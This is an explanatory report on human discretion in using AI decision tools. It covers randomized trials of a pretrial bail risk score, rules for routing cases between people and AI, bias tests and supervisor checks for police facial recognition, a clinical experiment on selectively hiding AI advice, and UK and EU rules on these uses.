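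Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases. Judges who see the score release 580 people who get no cash bail and then stay out of trouble, while judges who don't see it release 560 such people. Random assignment gives both arms about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail, although nobody knows that number. The judges without the score must therefore have required cash bail from about 20 more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. D'Amour points out that this design tests an AI system while a human still makes every real decision.

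Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. When judges did not see the recommendation, their decisions differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions, overall or for white or non-white people separately.

Following all of the score's recommendations would have required needless bail from more people than the judges did. The increase was clear for non-white people, even though the score does not use race. If requiring needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime, the judges' own decisions were better than the score's. At lower ratios, the data could not show which was better.

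Imai and colleagues also found that the score had little effect on racial differences in judges' decisions. They saw tentative signs that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the two. The data included only 154 non-white women and 246 white women, too few to estimate effects for each group separately.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it did not. Yet the researchers found no significant change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Their best guess is that the score predicted risk poorly and that bail deterred few people. They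 estimate that bail decisions could change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

These results are consistent with Dyevre's (2026) conclusion in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The finding on race covers only the judge's decision, not the arrests that came before it. Police also influenced the outcome data, because the researchers learned of new crimes through arrests. If officers arrest non-white people more readily, some bail decisions about them will look more justified than they were.

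Because the case number determined whether judges received the score, they also had no choice about consulting it. Judges who had to ask for the score might have asked more often for some defendants than for others, but the trial cannot show whether they would have.

### Deciding which cases should reach a person

An organisation could set a rule for when staff see the tool's output instead of leaving the choice to them. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the bail data to look for the best rule. Under the one they found, judges would see the score only for people with a warning for violence and fairly high scores for the other two risks. Compared with never showing the score, this would reduce wrong decisions by only about one per 100 cases.

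In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, updated August 2026) propose a more general method for deciding which cases an AI should decide alone and which should go to a person, with or without the AI's help. Testing every possible rule for assigning cases would be impractical, so they estimate a single function, $V(x)$, the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing the AI's estimated probability $x$ that the answer is "true". They call it a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, a designer needs no other information about how people behave.

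The AI alone is right with probability $x$ if it answers "true" and $1-x$ if it answers "false". It should therefore decide alone whenever

$$V(x) < \max(x, 1-x)$$

Here is a hypothetical example for checking factual claims:

| AI's estimate that the claim is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 88% | AI |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | Person |
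| 10% | 90% | 85% | AI |

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The wording must not matter, and "60%" must have the same effect whether the AI gives every claim in a batch 60% or gives half of them 30% and half 90%. This assumption can fail if the person and the AI rely on the same information.

To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues first estimated $V$ by having online participants judge claims while seeing the AI's estimate. They then used $V$ to predict the accuracy of five rules, and tested those rules on new claims. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy, which is strong support for the method on this task.

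The best rule let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate in those cases made almost no difference. When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule would send far fewer cases to people and be barely more accurate than full automation.

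In this experiment, the designer chose which cases came with AI help. $V$ contains no information about when people would ask for help themselves, and estimating $V$ from cases people chose themselves can give the wrong answer.

Suppose half the claims in the table's 60% row concern familiar subjects and half concern obscure ones. People who see the AI's estimate get 84% of the familiar claims right and 60% of the obscure ones, an average of 72%. If they open the AI only for obscure claims, the logged accuracy of people with AI help will be 60%, the same as that of the AI alone. A designer might then automate all these claims and lose people's better judgement on the familiar ones.

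An average $V$ can also hide differences between groups. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can estimate $V$ separately for different kinds of cases or people if they have enough data on each.

### Small groups and police scans

A trial large enough to measure a tool's overall effect may be far too small to compare its effects on different groups. Suppose one group made up a tenth of the women in MASAI and had the same detection rates as everyone else. The estimated gain for that group would be 1.4 cancers per 1,000, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 4.3.

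Comparing gains between groups takes even more data. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between their gains takes about four times the sample needed to detect the overall gain if the difference is as large as that gain, and about 16 times if it is half as large. Finding no significant difference between groups is therefore often weak evidence that they benefit equally.

For police face scans, the larger problem is that an experiment would burden people who never agreed to take part. Scanning random pedestrians would also break the South Wales rules, and the police could hardly call such scans strictly necessary. Randomly withholding the app could do harm if an officer arrested someone whom a quick scan would have identified.

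Police could instead randomise which officers get the app first, or which officers see a reminder to try other ways of identifying someone. Neither would require a scan that the rules forbid. But a trial in South Wales would be small, because officers there scanned only 271 people in 2025. If half the officers saw the reminder and it lowered the ethnic minority share of their scans from 24% to 15%, a year-long trial would have only about an even chance of detecting the change.

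### A design that measures the choice and the tool

For a tool that may help people, such as a cancer detector, a hospital could measure both the choice and the tool's effect by dividing cases at random into three arms:

1. Hidden: doctors cannot see the tool's result.
2. Free choice: doctors decide whether to open it.
3. Shown: doctors always see it.

The hospital would record every eligible patient before assigning an arm and run the tool silently on all of them. Jabarian and Reshidi's hiring experiment had a similar structure.

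The hidden and free-choice arms differ only in the cases where doctors open the tool, so dividing the difference in detection by the call rate gives the tool's effect on the patients doctors choose. The free-choice and shown arms differ only in the cases where doctors would leave the tool closed, so dividing their difference in detection by the share of those cases gives the effect the tool would have had on these patients if doctors had opened it.

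In this hypothetical example, detection rates are per 1,000 patients:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate under free choice | 60% | 20% |
| Detection, hidden | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Detection, free choice | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Detection, shown | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Effect where doctors call the tool | 1.2 / 0.6 = 2.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Effect where they do not | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.0 | 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75 |

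The tool would find 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 in either group if doctors always saw its results. When doctors choose freely, it finds 1.2 of these in group A and only 0.2 in group B. Doctors also choose less well in group B, because the patients they leave out would benefit more than the ones they pick. A trial with only the hidden and shown arms would have found no difference between the groups.

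These calculations assume that a result has the same effect whether or not the doctor asked for it. Doctors may pay less attention to results they did not request, which would make the tool look less useful for uncalled patients. Seeing results so often might also change doctors' habits in the free-choice arm. To check for such a change, the hospital could let a random tenth of its doctors choose freely for every patient and compare their call rates with the other doctors' rates in that arm.

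Because cancer is rare, the trial would have to be very large. With 50,000 patients per group in each arm, or 300,000 in total, the estimate of group B's gain under free choice would be 0.2 per 1,000, give or take 0.9. The estimate of the gain group B misses would be clearer, at 1.4 per 1,000, give or take 1.0. A hospital could measure call rates precisely with far fewer patients, and could study more common outcomes, such as reading time or recalls, in a smaller trial.

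The hidden arm becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that a tool helps. The shown arm is hard to justify if the tool burdens the people it is used on. Police testing a face-scanning app, for example, would have to leave out the shown arm, and could then estimate the app's effect only on the people officers choose to scan.

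## What happens when the choice is restricted or removed

If staff use a tool unevenly, their organisation can restrict their choice. It can run the tool on everyone, require a reason or a supervisor's approval for each use, or let the software determine when to give advice. Lawmakers can also impose limits. All of these measures leave some choice, but often a different person makes it.

### Live cameras

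With live facial recognition, officers don't choose whose face to check, because the cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that at least 13 British forces have used the technology.

Police still choose where to put the camera, whom to put on the watchlist, how close a match must be to set off an alert, and whether to stop the person after an alert. The location alone can create a large gap between groups. Suppose 20% of a city's residents belong to group A, but police park the camera van on a street where group A makes up 40% of passers-by. The ratio of scans per resident is then:

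$$\frac{0.40/0.20}{0.60/0.80} \approx 2.7$$

Members of group A are 2.7 times as likely to be scanned, although no officer chose anyone's face.

The government's examples suggest this could matter in practice. The two locations that the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gives as successes are Croydon, in south London, and the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture. At the 2021 census, about 23% of Croydon's residents were Black, compared with about 14% of all Londoners. But we can't infer from two success stories where forces usually place their cameras, and police may have chosen Croydon for its crime rate. A proper test would need the location of every deployment, the number of faces scanned there and an independent measure of how many wanted people were nearby.

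The watchlist can also burden people whom the software identifies correctly. At the 2026 carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching court orders or registration rules. The other 92% of stops led to no such arrest. Police have good reasons to check on registered offenders, but these stops resulted from the choice of whom to put on the watchlist, and testing the software's accuracy would not assess that choice.

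Live cameras help police find wanted people. They led to 173 arrests in a six-month pilot in Croydon, and to more than 1,300 across London between January 2024 and September 2025. Their main drawback is the loss of privacy. South Wales officers scanned 271 people with the phone app in all of 2025. A camera on a busy street could scan that many in minutes, and nearly all of them would be people nobody suspected of anything.

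### The Essex tests

Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test its live cameras. The researchers recruited 188 actors to walk past marked police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use. According to Wilding and Booth, the system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist and very rarely misidentified anyone. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and it recognised men more often than women.

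The system misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If each error had a 25% chance of affecting a Black participant, four or more of the six people would be Black about 4% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, as the researchers also concluded, but six errors are too few to measure the size of the gap.

Both findings could arise because the software gives higher similarity scores to Black faces in general, so the same threshold produces more correct matches and more false ones for Black people. If so, changing the settings might fix both, which some experts think is possible.

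A higher rate of correct matches can be a bias against a group, because it makes a wanted Black person more likely to be caught than an equally wanted white person who walks past the same van. This gap would also multiply any gap from the van's location. If the software recognised 60% of wanted people in group A and 45% in group B, and equal shares of both groups were wanted, the 2.7-fold difference in the earlier example would become about a 3.6-fold difference in recognitions.

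The National Physical Laboratory tested the same technology and found no statistically significant difference by race. As in the other study, Black men were the most likely to be matched correctly and white men the least. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a non-significant result does not establish that the rates are equal.

Essex Police paused its cameras, worked with the supplier on an update and sought a further academic assessment. By early 2026, it said it had revised its policies and was confident it could start again. Its spokesperson did not say whether the new policies changed where the vans go or who is on the watchlist.

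Scanning everyone makes it easier to measure how often the system misses people. The cameras in the test did not depend on an officer's choice, so the researchers could send volunteers past them and count how many the system missed. The same test of the phone app would also require getting officers to stop the volunteers.

### Running a medical tool on every patient

In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists could not leave some women out, but the screening programme still had to decide which AI scores would send a mammogram to a second radiologist. People who set such thresholds may never meet the patients, but their decisions affect far more of them than a single doctor's do.

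Using a tool on everyone also prevents staff from acting on what they know about its weaknesses. A doctor who turns off an AI scribe when a patient keeps switching languages may be preventing errors in the medical record. A hospital could still use that knowledge by making the tool the default and letting doctors turn it off if they give a brief reason. It would then have a record of the exceptions, which would also show where the software needs work.

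### Asking for a reason

Requiring reasons may do little by itself. South Wales officers already have to select a ground and a reason before every face scan, but the 4.2-fold gap between ethnic minority and white residents appeared anyway. A reason such as "gave false details" can reflect either a careful judgement or a hunch.

Recorded reasons are more useful if someone compares them later. If one officer selects "false details" five times as often as colleagues on the same shifts, a supervisor can ask why. But this takes time, and it works only for officers who scan often enough to show a pattern, which most officers in South Wales probably do not.

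### New York's supervisor checks

New York police have a stricter rule. When a face search produces a possible match, a second team member must look at it and a supervisor must approve it before detectives receive it, according to *Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Police officials described these reviews to the City Council in February 2025, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Facial recognition technology and concerns about algorithmic bias* (2025).

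The city's Department of Investigation published its findings on the system on 17 November 2026. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says the investigators found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, although the police largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology. The police said they were reviewing the investigators' report.

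CaraComp reports that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went ahead without the required supervisor's review. The often repeated figure of a third of 26,000 searches is less certain. The same account attributes the roughly 26,000 searches in 2025 to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, but CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to the Intelligence Division. If the first account is right, the unreviewed searches were a third of some other total, and CaraComp's estimate of 8,700 is wrong.

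Even if police had followed the rule perfectly, detectives could still have chosen whose photographs to submit. The rule restricts only how police respond to the tool's output, because supervisors review the match after the search.

A review of the match can also miss errors that have nothing to do with the face. In April 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search in a public lewdness case. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and said the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and the case was later dismissed. A supervisor who compared only the two faces might well have approved the match, because the clearest evidence against it was in the suspect's description.

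### Approval before the search

Some New York searches need permission in advance. Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) quotes a 2023 rule that a senior official must approve, for a stated reason, any search outside the police's own photo collection. CaraComp reports nearly 100 approved requests to search photographs through US Customs and Border Protection. That is far fewer than the 26,000 ordinary searches, perhaps only because detectives need outside photographs less often. The number of refused requests would better show whether the rule limits searches.

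People can also get around an approval rule by asking someone else to run the search. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which provides lawyers to people who cannot afford them, alleges that a second police unit searched for a suspect after the main unit had found no match, and that the fire department ran searches that police rules would not have allowed. The organisation represents Williams and wants to ban police use of the technology, so it is not a neutral source. Even so, if one unit's searches fall after it introduces an approval rule, an auditor should check whether another unit's searches rose.

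Investigators reportedly also broke policy by using public photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects. The officer then chose the input as well as whether to search, and a supervisor who saw only the resulting match might not have noticed the substitution.

The workload seems manageable. If each review took five minutes, 26,000 of them would take about 2,200 hours a year, or somewhat more than one full-time job. In South Wales, supervisors would have handled less than one request a day in 2025. The bigger drawback there would be that the person in the street would have to wait while the officer asked for permission.

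Whether approval reduces bias depends partly on what the supervisor sees. A supervisor who works with the same officers every day may share their assumptions about who looks suspicious. One possible safeguard is for the supervisor to decide from a written description of the circumstances, without the person's name, ethnicity or photograph. But the officer would write that description, so the officer's bias could still affect the decision.

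Requiring a supervisor's approval is a poor remedy when doctors use a helpful tool too rarely for a group of patients. The supervisor can reject a weak request but does not see the patients for whom nobody made one. The extra step would probably make doctors use the tool even less. For a cancer detector, it would make more sense to require doctors to give a reason when they decide not to use it.

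### Letting the software withhold its advice

Another approach lets software decide when people should see an AI's advice. In selective prediction, the system hides predictions that seem likely to be wrong and tells the user to decide without them. This should protect people from bad advice, provided they then decide as well as they would have without any AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read real, slightly altered cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each has its own treatment. A patient can have several at once, so the clinicians made three separate decisions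 per case.

The experiment worked as follows:

1. Each clinician treated three patients without AI.
2. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two versions of an AI tool, which scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100.
3. Each clinician treated six more patients. For three of them, at least one of the AI's predictions was potentially harmful.
4. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the tool replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that the model "defers to you".

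The table covers only the decisions for which selective prediction would hide the AI's advice.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the advice prevented nearly all of the extra needless treatment. But clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong advice, and 11 percentage points more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, for this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one.

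They suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The clinicians had to confirm before starting that the message didn't mean this, so a brief warning is apparently not enough. Another possibility is that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily.

The comparison with no AI is weaker because every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the later misses. However, tired or bored clinicians would probably have given more needless treatment as well. The comparison between the two versions of the AI is stronger because clinicians were randomly assigned to a version.

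Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one at work and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group had only 78 people and included more men, older clinicians and physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

Hiding all of the AI's advice may also be safer than hiding one prediction out of three. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw either all of the AI's advice or none. Withholding the advice reduced the harm from errors. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, hiding the AI's estimate in uncertain cases made almost no difference. The effect of hiding advice seems to depend on the task and on what people can still see.

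A real system would probably do worse than the one in this experiment. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Hospital software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, usually from the model's uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones.

The software could also withhold advice more often for one group. Suppose 1,000 patients in each of two groups need a treatment, and the software withholds its advice for 10% of group A and 30% of group B. If withholding advice raises the share of missed treatments by 11 percentage points, as in the experiment, clinicians will miss 11 extra treatments in group A and 33 in group B, even though they make decisions the same way for both groups. These figures don't count any benefit from the advice clinicians do see.

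The remaining choice is the level of uncertainty at which the software withholds advice, which will often be set by a developer or a hospital committee. This threshold is at least a written rule, so an auditor can test it on past cases and count how often it would leave each group without advice, which would be much harder to do for the habits of a hundred doctors.

### The UK proposals

The British government announced plans for new facial recognition laws on 4 November 2026. The laws would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and create an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. Police could use facial recognition in an area only when they believe wanted people could be there. The government would also write a legally binding code of practice with the watchdog.

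The condition about wanted people would limit where police put live cameras, but it seems fairly weak, because wanted people could be present in almost any large town centre. If police use past arrests to judge where wanted people are likely to be, they will tend to send cameras to neighbourhoods where they already arrest the most people.

The condition does not fit the phone app well, since an officer using it has already stopped someone. The Home Office announcement does not mention recording or justifying individual searches, though the code of practice could add such a rule. Bias tests would not replace that rule, since the software in South Wales had already passed one.

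These are plans, and British police currently work under a mixture of data protection, equality and human rights law. The Data Protection Act 2018 required police computer systems to log who looked up personal data, when and with what justification, with some exceptions for older systems. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the need to log the justification. A force can still require one, as South Wales does, but without a general legal duty it could drop that requirement more easily.

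### The EU's AI Act

The EU has much stricter rules for live facial recognition. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. As a result, police largely no longer decide where and why to use live facial recognition.

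Other duties apply to organisations that use "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring and policing tools. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so they are probably not in force yet.

| Use of AI | What the Act requires for each use | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Outside approval, for a permitted purpose | Yes |
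| Police face searches of recorded images | An entry in the police file, and outside approval for some searches | Probably not |
| Hiring screens and most other high-risk tools | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Probably not |

The approval rule for recorded images does not apply when police make a first attempt to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. This exception would probably cover many searches like those in New York, where a detective has a picture from a security camera and wants to identify the person.

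The phone app might also be exempt from the approval rules. The Act's preamble says police may use such systems during an identity check, without prior approval under the Act, if someone refuses or is unable to identify themselves. These are nearly the same reasons that South Wales officers select in their app. An EU country could therefore give its officers a similar app and much the same discretion.

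The duty to keep logs would help auditors check what a hiring screen or medical tool did, but the logs would begin only when someone ran it. The Act does not require the people overseeing a high-risk system to record when or why they decide not to use it. An employer could follow the logging and oversight rules and still have no record of which applicants bypassed the screen.

Lawmakers could close this gap for hospitals and employers fairly cheaply, since both already keep a file on each patient or applicant. Policing is harder because a law that made officers record everyone they considered scanning would create a database of people who had merely caught an officer's attention. Reviewing a random sample of body-worn video would reveal less about each person's movements, and reviewers could delete their notes on individuals once the count was done.
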